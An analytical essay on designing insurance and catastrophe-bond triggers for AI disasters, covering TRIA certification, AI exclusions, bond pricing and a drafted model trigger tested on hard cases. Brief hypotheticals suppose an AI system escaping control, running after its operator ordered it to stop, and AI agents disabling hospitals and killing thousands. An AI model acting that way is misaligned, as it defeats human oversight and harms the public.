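The closest case was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it terrorism, but Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* put the property and casualty losses at around $2.5 million, half the minimum, so the Secretary was not allowed to certify it. The Treasury could have announced this as soon as the losses were clear. Instead, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023), it reviewed the bombing internally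 without telling anyone, and about 17 months later a spokesperson said only that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. That could mean either that the Secretary had refused to certify the bombing or that he had yet to decide. Insurers told GAO that if the Treasury stayed silent again after an attack, they might not know whether to pay claims and could break state laws or their own contracts.

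One business owner had bought terrorism cover and claimed $9,000. The Boston broadcaster WGBH reported that his insurer refused because nobody had certified the attack, and that he then cancelled the cover. Congress had written the $5 million minimum for certification for a programme that shares the cost of very large attacks, but his policy required the same certification even for small losses. Parties to an AI contract that relies on an official declaration should check what else the declaration requires and whom it favors. Certification can hurt a customer who declined terrorism cover and whose policy excludes certified acts.

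For its 2015 study, the Treasury asked whether the Secretary should face a deadline. Seven of the nine respondents recommended one or thought it reasonable, and the suggested limits ranged from under 30 days to 90. The Treasury answered that an inflexible deadline could expire before investigators had established the nature of an attack. That is a fair concern about motive, but it would not have justified the Treasury's silence about the Boston bombing, where the losses alone were enough to decide the question.

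A bill that the House of Representatives passed on 29 June 2026 would set a 90-day timeframe and raise the minimum loss to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Roundtable Weekly. The public power association APPA reported that the bill's drafters had loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request. The bill also requires a public notice within 30 days. The committee report on the U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) counts the 30 days from the start of the certification process, whereas the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* counts them from the attack. The Treasury never opened a formal process for the Boston bombing, so the committee's version would not have required a notice in that case.

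The two laws give officials similar power, and in both cases the official followed the written threshold. The nuclear regulator published its calculations and answered its critics, so they could at least see which finding they had to dispute, while the Treasury's critics could not. An official who decides whether an AI trigger has been met should therefore have to publish reasons by a deadline that runs from the event. The official should also have no budget at stake. This conflict of interest was not a problem in Boston, because the government then shared losses only above $100 million. After a $50 billion disaster, however, the Treasury would be deciding whether the government had to pay much of the bill.

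TRIA would probably not cover most AI catastrophes. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025) gives three reasons why cyberattacks are hard to certify: they may not be violent or dangerous, the attackers may only want money, and the damage may occur on servers abroad. An AI system that escaped control would raise another problem because the law requires an "individual" to have committed the act.

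### What insurers exclude and cover

Much of the cost of an AI failure would now fall on insurance policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage and are trying to end it before a large loss occurs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and property damage. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed their own exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such exclusions by the time the report came out in July.

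The standard wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". Trout and colleagues consider this workable for an exclusion, but note that it does not distinguish a chatbot that writes a paragraph and waits from an agent that spends hours moving money. The word "responses" could also cover more than its drafters intended. If a bank's scoring model wrongly rejects a loan, an insurer might argue that the rejection was a response.

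A few insurers explicitly cover AI. Some add this cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit, and others sell separate policies for failures such as false outputs, leaked data and copyright infringement. These policies pay up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much.

A business that buys both kinds of policy could still find that neither pays. Suppose its AI agent deletes a customer's records. The general insurer refuses because generative AI caused the loss. The AI insurer also refuses, because its policy excludes failures of the underlying model, which another company supplied. Trout and colleagues recommend that exclusion for now, since three suppliers account for over 80% of the market and one defect could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. But they admit that without proper logs it is often impossible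 to tell whether the model or the customer's settings were at fault. The business would then have to win a dispute about causation with at least one insurer, and only the model's supplier might have the evidence.

Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to publish standard wording for AI definitions, exclusions and triggers. They also suggest that contracts specify when related losses count as one, for example when a bad dataset causes many similar errors. Standard wording would stop two policies from defining the same thing differently, and courts would have to interpret each term only once. However, it could also repeat one drafting mistake across the whole market. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which issues its own safety standard for AI agents and would benefit if insurers adopted more standards. His argument for common definitions does not depend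 on that standard, and he has co-authors from insurers, universities and AI companies.

### A bond that waits for a court

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds for losses beyond what insurers will cover. It compares three triggers. Court-awarded damages are an accurate but slow measure. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not indicate a catastrophe. Using the industry's total losses attributed to AI would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but each developer would bear less of the cost of its own failures.

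The article suggests combining the first two. Specified technical failures would put the money in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it, and the final payment would follow once a court had confirmed liability. It calculates the price as follows:

yearly cost = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support between $350 million and $500 million of collateral. The formula adds the expected loss to a multiple of that loss, whereas bond market multiples already include it. By the market's measure, investors would receive five to seven times the expected loss, similar to what Beazley's cyber bonds paid. If the market multiple were four to six instead, the cost would be 8% to 12% and the collateral would be about $420 million to $625 million.

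The 2% expected loss matters far more than this, and no loss record supports it. At an expected loss of 0.5%, the same formula and premiums would support $1.4 billion to $2 billion of collateral. At 5%, they would support only $143 million to $200 million. A looser trigger also fires more often, which raises the expected loss, so nobody can estimate the size of this market until the trigger is written.

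The proposal's upper estimate of the initial collateral is $500 million, half the $1 billion in property damage that California's SB 53 sets as a threshold for catastrophic risk. The article expects the market to grow to $3 billion to $5 billion, and argues that the price would be useful from the start because it would reflect investors' view of the danger. If nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, it says, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they could not tell what would trigger a loss, or because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful that prices would be informative, since developers know much more about their systems than investors do and somebody still has to pay for a costly assessment.

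The principal of a catastrophe bond already sits in a trust account, so the escrow step would mainly keep investors from getting their money back when the bond expires. That protects victims, but the contract has to specify who pays investors while they wait. If the developer had to continue the payments, a six-year lawsuit would add $72 million on a $100 million bond that costs 12% a year. If the payments stopped, investors would carry the same risk for nothing and would ask for a higher price at the start.

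Requiring a court ruling also causes problems when a case settles. Merck and Mondelez both settled their claims over NotPetya without a final ruling on who had launched the attack. If an AI developer settled with its victims, no court would confirm liability and the bond would not pay. If the contract counted settlements as rulings, the developer could agree to pay victims too much, because the money would come from investors. The contract could let an independent expert decide whether a settlement was reasonable.

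The combination would also miss more catastrophes than either part alone. If the technical trigger caught 80% of them and courts confirmed liability in 70% of those, the bond would pay out in only 56% of catastrophes. In some of the missed cases, the AI system would plainly have caused the harm but the developer would have broken no legal duty. Not paying in those cases is acceptable if the bond exists to protect the developer from lawsuits, but not if it exists to compensate victims.

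### Letting developers write their own triggers

In a related design, the AI risk bond, each developer defines its own trigger before the sale instead of using standard wording. The rationale is that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might misbehave. Independent auditors assess the developer and the trigger. Investors then demand a higher return if the wording is weak, so developers have a reason to improve it.

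The underlying economics are simple. Suppose investors lose everything if the trigger fires, and q is the chance that it does. Investors who cared only about the average result would want:

return if the trigger does not fire = safe return ÷ (1 − q)

If a safe asset turns $100 into $104 and q is 2%, the bond has to turn $100 into about $106.12. Investors who dislike risk would want more. A developer can lower its cost by making its system safer or, in most cases, by disclosing enough to convince investors that extreme outcomes are unlikely.

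The developer can also lower its cost by writing a trigger that almost never fires. If q falls to 0.1% because the wording excludes nearly every realistic disaster, $104.10 is enough. Investors would penalize vague wording because they could not estimate q, but they would welcome wording that was clear and far too narrow. Future victims would lose from such wording, and they do not take part in the sale. If the law required developers to have such a bond, both the developer and its investors would prefer one that was nearly useless. Auditors could object, but the regulator would do better to set a minimum list of events that every bond must cover and let developers add to it.

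### Layers of cover

Trout and colleagues treat bonds as one part of an arrangement that also includes a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, special liability rules, and a government that pays for the largest losses. They model it on the current Price-Anderson system, in which ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of losses from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and any further coverage comes from the government.

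Layers that begin at a sum of money have an advantage over TRIA because each starts to pay when claims use up the one before it, without a Secretary having to declare the event a catastrophe. The parties still have to agree on which claims count, but special liability rules could narrow that dispute. Under strict liability, claimants do not have to prove fault, and under exclusive liability they can sue only one designated party, such as the developer, even if other companies contributed to the harm. A court would then mainly have to decide what caused the loss and how large it was, as after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. That would also shorten the wait for a bond that depends on a court's decision.

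### Who decides that a loss is "AI-attributed"

An industry-wide trigger would still leave the parties arguing about cause, but over many individual claims instead of one company. Suppose a bond pays once AI-attributed losses reach $5 billion, and after a bad year the parties agree that AI caused $4 billion in losses but disagree about another $3 billion. The bond then pays only if the reporting agency attributes at least a third of the disputed amount to AI.

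The agency would get its data from insurers, and whether they attributed a loss to AI would depend on the policies they had sold. An insurer whose policy excludes AI has a reason to blame AI for a loss, because it then pays nothing, while one that sells AI cover has a reason to blame something else. Excluded losses produce no payment, so an index of paid claims would fall as exclusions spread, even if the harm was growing.

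Drafters could have an assessor rule once on each incident. If the assessor found that AI had played one of the roles named in the contract, all losses from that incident would count, however the insurers had classified them. The total would be less precise, because some of those losses would have happened anyway, but the parties would have a few rulings to dispute instead of thousands.

### Whether sharing makes developers careless

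Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and one of them could halve its chance by spending $300,000 a year on a safety measure. If that developer has a $100 million bond that only its own failures can trigger, priced at the expected loss, the measure saves it $500,000 a year and is worth buying. If all five split the cost of one $100 million bond equally, the measure still lowers the bond's cost by $500,000, but the developer that paid for it gets only $100,000 of the saving.

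AI Frontiers proposes to correct this with a Catastrophic Risk Index, a safety score from independent assessors that would raise or lower each developer's payments. In the example, the careful developer would need a discount of more than $300,000. This could work if the score tracks the actual risk, but a developer could lower its payments by improving whatever the assessors measure, some of which may be cheaper to improve than safety.

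Sharing losses also gives developers a reason to watch one another, because each has to help pay for its rivals' disasters. Trout and colleagues think that mutual insurers have the best historical record of combining private oversight with lasting financial protection, and cite the one that American nuclear operators own. Developers can use a mutual to make each other more careful only if it can inspect their systems and charge more or refuse cover. Because AI developers have trade secrets to protect from each other, the inspectors would have to report to the mutual without passing technical details to its members.

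### Whether a developer would report the event

A technical trigger has no effect if nobody learns of the failure. Developers would normally want their bond to pay, but reporting the failure could also help the people suing them. Suppose a developer has a $100 million bond and faces a $1 billion lawsuit. If it keeps quiet, the bond does not pay and it has a 30% chance of losing the lawsuit, so its expected cost is $300 million. If it reports the failure, the evidence raises its chance of losing to 60%. It then expects to owe $600 million and collect $60 million from the bond, for a net cost of $540 million. Keeping quiet therefore saves it an expected $240 million, provided nobody finds out.

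With a $1 billion bond, the same developer would report at once, because the bond would pay the whole judgement. Developers are therefore most tempted to hide an event when cover is small compared with the possible damages, as it would be in a market of $500 million. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence from cyber insurance that parties bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim, and that governments adjust the rules on what evidence claimants can obtain in court. The report would help only after somebody has made a claim. Changing the evidence rules could make developers more open, but might also deprive victims of evidence they need.

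Under the nuclear regulations, any affected person can ask the Commission to decide whether an extraordinary nuclear occurrence has happened, so the operator does not control whether the process starts. An AI bond could likewise let victims, insurers or an outside evaluator notify the trustee of a suspected event. The trustee would then hold the money for perhaps 30 days while an assessor checked the developer's logs.

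The contract also needs a penalty for concealment, but cancelling the cover would leave victims with less money because of something the developer did. The bond could instead pay as normal and entitle investors to recover their loss from the developer if it knew of the event and failed to report it.

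## A model trigger, drafted and tested on hard cases

A penalty for hiding an event works only if the contract specifies which events count, who judges them and by when. The draft below sets out those rules. It is new, so no insurer, government or forecasting site has used it, and lawyers would have to adapt it before anyone signed it. It puts the test for harm before the test for cause, because people can usually agree on how many died long before they agree on why.

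In the basic version, a seller puts $200 million in trust, and a buyer receives it if a catastrophe passes both stages.

### The draft

| Clause | Wording | Failure that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | An Event is whatever a Source reports under a single name or number. It must begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029. | Each party counts one attack as two, or five outages as one, whenever that pays better. |
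| 2. Harm (Stage 1) | An Event passes Stage 1, whatever its cause, if the World Health Organization reports at least 10,000 deaths from it or Property Claim Services estimates at least $30 billion of insured losses. Estimates of excess deaths do not count. | An argument about the cause holds up the count of the harm. |
| 3. Revised figures | The figure must stay at or above the threshold for 30 days in a row, ending by the Reading Date, 18 months after the Event began. Later changes to the figure, or to any detail behind it, have no effect. | The total and the details behind it have different cut-off dates, as in Mariah Re. |
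| 4. Successor source | Schedule A names two replacements for each Source. The first takes over if the Source reports nothing on the Event within 90 days. If the Source's figure is over a year old and both replacements differ from it by at least 20%, the median of the three applies. | The main source goes silent or leaves an old figure in place, as NatCatSERVICE did after Typhoon Jebi. |
| 5. Claim | Within 30 days after an Event passes Stage 1, the Buyer must name an AI system and the work it did. Otherwise the claim ends. An AI system is software that learned its behaviour mainly from data. | The panel has to investigate every large hurricane. |
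| 6. Panel | At signing, the parties agree on nine names. The Trustee later draws three by lot. No member may have worked for a party or an AI developer in the previous three years, and the fee is the same whatever they decide. | The parties choose the judges after learning which answer they need. |
| 7. Causal test (Stage 2) | Would the harm have stayed below both thresholds if people without AI had done the AI system's work, at the speed people can manage? It does not matter whether anyone ordered, approved or misused that work. | A hurried human signature takes the AI system out of the story. |
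| 8. Standard of proof | The answer is Yes if the Panel considers this more likely than not. | Panel members agree on the facts but not on how sure they have to be. |
| 9. Logs | Each party keeps the records of its AI systems until the contract ends, and gives the Panel any record it requests within 60 days. If a party does not, the Panel assumes that the record would have helped the other party. | A party wins by deleting the evidence. |
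| 10. Deadline and default | The Panel answers within 180 days of the claim and publishes its reasons. If fewer than two members have answered Yes by then, the answer is No. | The question stays open for years, like the origin of COVID-19. |
| 11. Open cases | Schedule B lists sample cases and their results. If the wording leaves a case open, the Panel follows the most similar one. | The loser appeals to the spirit of the contract. |
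| 12. Money | The Trustee holds the $200 million until the Panel answers, even if the term has ended, and then pays the winner. A court may set the answer aside only for fraud or bribery. | One party keeps the money for years while the other sues. |

### Counting the harm

The two thresholds in clause 2 should describe disasters of similar size. Manifold's question about $1 billion of losses counts each death as $10 million. At that rate, 10,000 deaths correspond to $100 billion of damage, and insurers would owe $30 billion if they covered 30% of it. The Jebi swaps used Property Claim Services only for the United States, so the parties would need a licence that extends its estimates to other countries and to cyber losses.

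One candidate for Schedule A is Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that rates cyber events from one to five. It covers events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect multiple organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*. techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* says the centre aims to finish a rating within 30 days of detecting an event. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, urges the United States and other countries to copy it. The speed is attractive, but a rating is not a sum of money. The scale also depends partly on how many British organisations an event affects, and a theft from a single company would not count.

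Clause 3 fixes a date, whereas some bonds wait for a final report. After Hurricane Patricia, investors in a $100 million class of Mexican notes lost half their principal, but AIR Worldwide could not confirm the loss until the National Hurricane Center published its revised pressure estimates (Artemis, *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss*). Waiting makes sense for hurricanes because the center routinely publishes such reports, but no agency has to publish one on an AI disaster.

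The parties should still be able to correct mistakes before the Reading Date. In 2016, drought insurance for Malawi did not pay at first, although crops had failed widely. Clyde & Co's *Parametric Insurance Paper* explains that farmers had switched to a crop with a shorter growing cycle, and that the policy paid once the model included the switch. Under clause 3, such a correction counts if it arrives at least 30 days before that date.

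Clauses 3 and 4 would have reversed the result of the Jebi case. The median of the three estimates would have replaced NatCatSERVICE's old figure in January 2020. By early February, less than a month before the Reading Date, that median would have been above the threshold for the required 30 days. This is weak evidence for the draft, since Jebi inspired the rule.

The replacement steps also depend only on dates and figures. In the Jebi case, the funds argued that the parties had to try the earlier steps for replacing a source before anyone could use the later ones. Hargun rejected that reading because it could have prevented the parties from finding a replacement in time, but they had to go to court to settle the question.

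### Asking about the cause

Stage 2 looks harder to settle because it asks what would have happened without AI, but under clause 10 only the panel's vote matters. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively that the criteria had or had not come true. A clairvoyant could do so here by seeing how the panel will vote, even without seeing a world in which people had done the AI system's work.

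Metaculus also warns against conditions of this type. Its checklist for approving questions advises against relying on whether a person or group says particular words. One of its bad examples is the question on whether a US federal body would "conclude" that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People under pressure choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about what they meant. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms. The draft can use this exception because the panel has to answer Yes or No to a question that somebody else wrote. Unlike a health agency, the panel also has a contract and a deadline.

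The credit market already has a panel like the one in clause 6. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) sends the question to three outside reviewers when an ISDA committee cannot reach 80% agreement on whether a borrower has defaulted. The reviewers come from a standing list that excludes anyone who has worked for a committee member in the three years before nomination. If the committee cannot agree unanimously on all three, its secretary fills the remaining places by lot. The two sides submit written arguments within seven business days, and the reviewers decide within five more. The reviewers may not speak to one side's advocate unless the other side can take part.

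In December 2025 the reviewers decided their first question in almost a decade. The committee had split over whether the packaging company Ardagh restructured its debt when enough lenders agreed, or only when the deal's remaining conditions were met. Jones Day, which argued for the winning side, reports in *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) that the reviewers unanimously agreed with the committee's minority. Their decision affected an estimated 1,100 contracts with a face value of more than $3.5 billion. Outsiders can therefore overrule most of the firms on a committee and still produce a result the market uses. The reviewers were interpreting public documents, but a panel on AI would need records from private servers, so clause 10 allows 180 days instead of 12 business days.

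The panel also needs a long list of candidates. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *External Review Panel List* (2025) lists only four people for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If each had a 40% chance of being unavailable or having a conflict of interest, there would be a 52% chance that fewer than three could serve. ISDA's rules suspend the review in that case. Under the model trigger, the deadline would pass and the seller would win by default. With nine candidates, the chance of having fewer than three drops to 2.5%.

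Insurance policies do not always say how to decide what caused a loss. Lloyd's requires clauses on state-backed cyberattacks to set out a robust basis for attributing them, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*. But the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a review of policy wordings, found no attribution rule in clauses from Beazley and the broker Marsh. Insurers that use these clauses must tell Lloyd's how they expect to handle attribution. A customer who never saw that explanation could dispute it, so the model trigger puts the whole procedure in the contract.

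Clause 11 addresses a disagreement among people who write forecast questions about how to resolve ambiguous wording. *Systematizing Epistemics* includes the view that intent should guide the result, whereas Metaculus follows the text wherever it can. Intent is a poor guide when a buyer and a seller signed the same contract for opposite reasons. Sample cases let them record what they both meant before either knows which interpretation will pay. Without sample cases, they may have to settle what the terms mean after the event. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly" meant, and an arbiter had to define them.

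### When the panel cannot decide

Clause 10 settles undecided cases in the seller's favour. The choice is partly arbitrary, but the parties can put a price on it:

expected yearly payment = limit × chance of a claim × (share answered Yes + share undecided × fraction paid when undecided)

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a claim reaches the panel, and that the panel answers Yes in 20% of cases, No in 50% and cannot decide in 30%. With a $200 million limit, the expected payment is $800,000 a year if undecided cases pay nothing, $1.4 million if they pay half and $2 million if they pay in full. The default for undecided cases alone can therefore change the fair price by a factor of 2.5, and a buyer who accepts a default of No should insist on the lower price.

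The default also affects what each party gains from confusion. If undecided cases pay nothing, a seller saves $200 million by turning a probable Yes into an undecided one. Clause 9 removes much of that incentive when the seller holds the records. It has no effect when somebody outside the contract holds them, such as an army or a person who downloaded an open model, because it would be unfair to penalize the seller for someone else's silence.

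A stronger rule would reverse the burden of proof, as the presumption discussed earlier does. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Updated Model Cyber Clauses for Contingency Business* (2025) did this in two clauses for event-cancellation insurance. In an AI contract, a reversed burden could penalize a seller that had never had access to the relevant system. Clause 9 is fairer because it penalizes a party only for failing to produce records it could have produced.

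### Five hard cases and an easy one

The table applies the draft to cases from earlier sections. Most of them fail Stage 1, so the third column shows how the panel would probably answer if the thresholds had been low enough for them to pass. The last row is an invented case that the trigger ought to catch.

| Case | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Objection that the loser would still raise |
|---|---|---|---|
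| Minab strike | No, with 157 deaths | No by default, unless the US government was the seller and withheld its records | Buyer: the threshold ignores 157 deaths that AI may have helped to cause. |
| Binance theft | No, since the whole theft came to $6.3 billion | Probably No, because the hackers might have reached the wallets without the AI tool | Buyer: they did use the tool, and the other route is a guess. |
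| Five outages in one week | No, if the source lists five events and each is below the thresholds | Possibly Yes for the agency that was patching a flaw found by AI, and No for the rest | Buyer: the source should have treated the outages as one event. |
| Pandemic of disputed origin | Yes | No by default | Buyer: nobody has ruled out AI, and new evidence may appear next year. |
| Psychological harm spread over millions of users | No, unless WHO counts 10,000 deaths under one name | No by default | Buyer: more people suffered than in many disasters that would count. |
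| AI agents disable hospitals in 30 countries within an hour, and 14,000 people die | Yes | Yes, if the logs show that no human team could have attacked so many at once | Seller: criminals could have done the same damage over several weeks. |

All five hard cases resolve to No. A trigger that never fired would get the same results, so these cases show only that the draft avoids false firings. The hospital attack shows that the draft can fire, but one invented case isn't enough to estimate how often it would miss a real catastrophe.

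The answer on Minab depends on who signed the contract. If the US government had sold the cover, clause 9 would let the panel hold its unpublished records against it, but if an AI company had sold it, the lack of those records would help the company. Buyers should therefore check who is likely to hold the evidence and ask that party to sign at least clause 9.

A deadline can force the panel to answer before the cause of a catastrophe is settled, as the COVID-19 pandemic shows. WHO had reported far more than 10,000 deaths from COVID-19 by 9 April 2020, so the pandemic would have passed Stage 1 by 9 May at the latest. With 30 days for the claim and 180 for the panel, the answer would have been due by early December. Seven months is very little time to trace a virus, but a much longer deadline would not have helped, since the origin was still in dispute in 2026.

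The outages show a mistake in the draft. Suppose people working without AI would not have found the agency's software flaw that year. Then nobody would have rushed out the patch that failed, so under clause 7 the outage would count as caused by AI. But the AI system did useful work in finding the flaw, which could have led to something worse if left open. Schedule B should list this as a case that does not count. Other drafts may have similar mistakes, and the parties can look for them by testing the causal question on uses of AI that they both approve of.

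A buyer may also find that clauses 7 and 8 exclude much of the misuse that worries people. In the earlier example of a pathogen that killed 20,000 people, the chance that the chatbot had made the difference was one-third, so the panel would have to answer No. A standard of 30% would change the answer to Yes, and the seller would charge more for it.

### Changes for a forecast, a treaty and a bond

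How sure the panel has to be should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Acting is worthwhile once the probability that AI was responsible is higher than:

minimum probability = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

With a $200 million payment, either mistake gives the same sum to the wrong party, so the minimum probability is 50%, which matches "more likely than not". If failing to halt a dangerous system would do nine times as much harm as a needless halt, the minimum is 10%. Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about that ratio, so they need to negotiate the minimum before they sign.

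| Use | Speed | Standard of proof | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The draft's dates can stay | More likely than not | Nobody, since an undecided question earns no score |
| Treaty | A temporary halt within 72 hours, then a panel answer within 30 days | 10% for the temporary halt, more likely than not for a lasting one | The government that holds the records |
| Bond | A quarter of the money soon after Stage 1, and the rest after Stage 2 | More likely than not | Both sides, since an undecided case pays half of the rest |

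A forecasting site should ask about the two stages separately. Metaculus can do this with a conditional pair, in which forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. If the condition is not met, Metaculus cancels the question that depended on it. In the earlier example of a harm-only trigger, the sceptic and the worried buyer disagreed about both how likely the harm was and whether AI would be responsible for it. Two questions would show these disagreements separately instead of merging them.

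If the panel cannot decide, the site should cancel the second question too, because a default of No would reward sceptics for missing evidence. The drawback is that forecasters would get scores only for the clearer cases. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so the panel should publish a one-word answer above its reasons. Under the checklist, sums in questions that run for ten years or more should generally rise with inflation, which would apply to the $30 billion.

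In a treaty, Stage 1 could be triggered by a list of warning events, such as a system still running 24 hours after its operator ordered it to stop, because it cannot wait for deaths. The Chancery Lane Project's *Parametric Insurance Incentives for the Protection of Coral Reefs*, a set of sample contract clauses, includes a payment triggered by a warning. The insurer pays 25% in advance if an agreed weather source predicts a severe enough storm at least 24 hours ahead, so that the insured can prepare the reef. If the storm misses, the insured returns the money with its next premium. A treaty could similarly start with a temporary halt that ends unless the panel confirms it.

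A drafting note to the same clauses suggests making the notice automatic instead of leaving it to the insured. A treaty needs this even more, because the government that has to report a warning event would also have to stop. Any other party should be able to start the process. If the government opens its records and the panel still cannot decide within 30 days, the temporary halt ends. If the government refuses to open them, the halt continues, so the government cannot gain time by keeping the panel out.

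A bond has to provide money quickly. Jamaica's calculation agent confirmed a full payout nine days after Hurricane Melissa's landfall, but the draft could take seven months after Stage 1. Clyde & Co describe hybrid policies that release emergency money on a parametric trigger and top it up once assessors have measured the loss. A $200 million AI bond could likewise pay $50 million when the sponsor makes its claim and the other $150 million if the panel answers Yes. The sponsor would keep the first payment even after a No. But to prevent it from collecting $50 million after any hurricane by blaming an AI system, it would have to return the payment if the panel found no reasonable basis for the claim.

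An undecided case would pay half of the remaining $150 million, for a total of $125 million. Under the same assumptions, and if every claim had a reasonable basis, the expected payment would rise from $800,000 to about $2.05 million a year. Investors would charge for the increase, part of which would cover catastrophes that AI did not cause.

They would also want to know what happens if the bond matures while the panel is still working. IBRD's *Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes due December 29, 2023* (2021), the terms of Jamaica's first catastrophe bond, allowed the notes to be extended in whole or in part. In a partial extension, investors get back the principal that is no longer at risk. The longest wait under clauses 5 and 10 is 210 days, which would cost about $10 million if investors earned 12% a year on the remaining $150 million. The sponsor should pay this, since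 it decides whether to make a claim.
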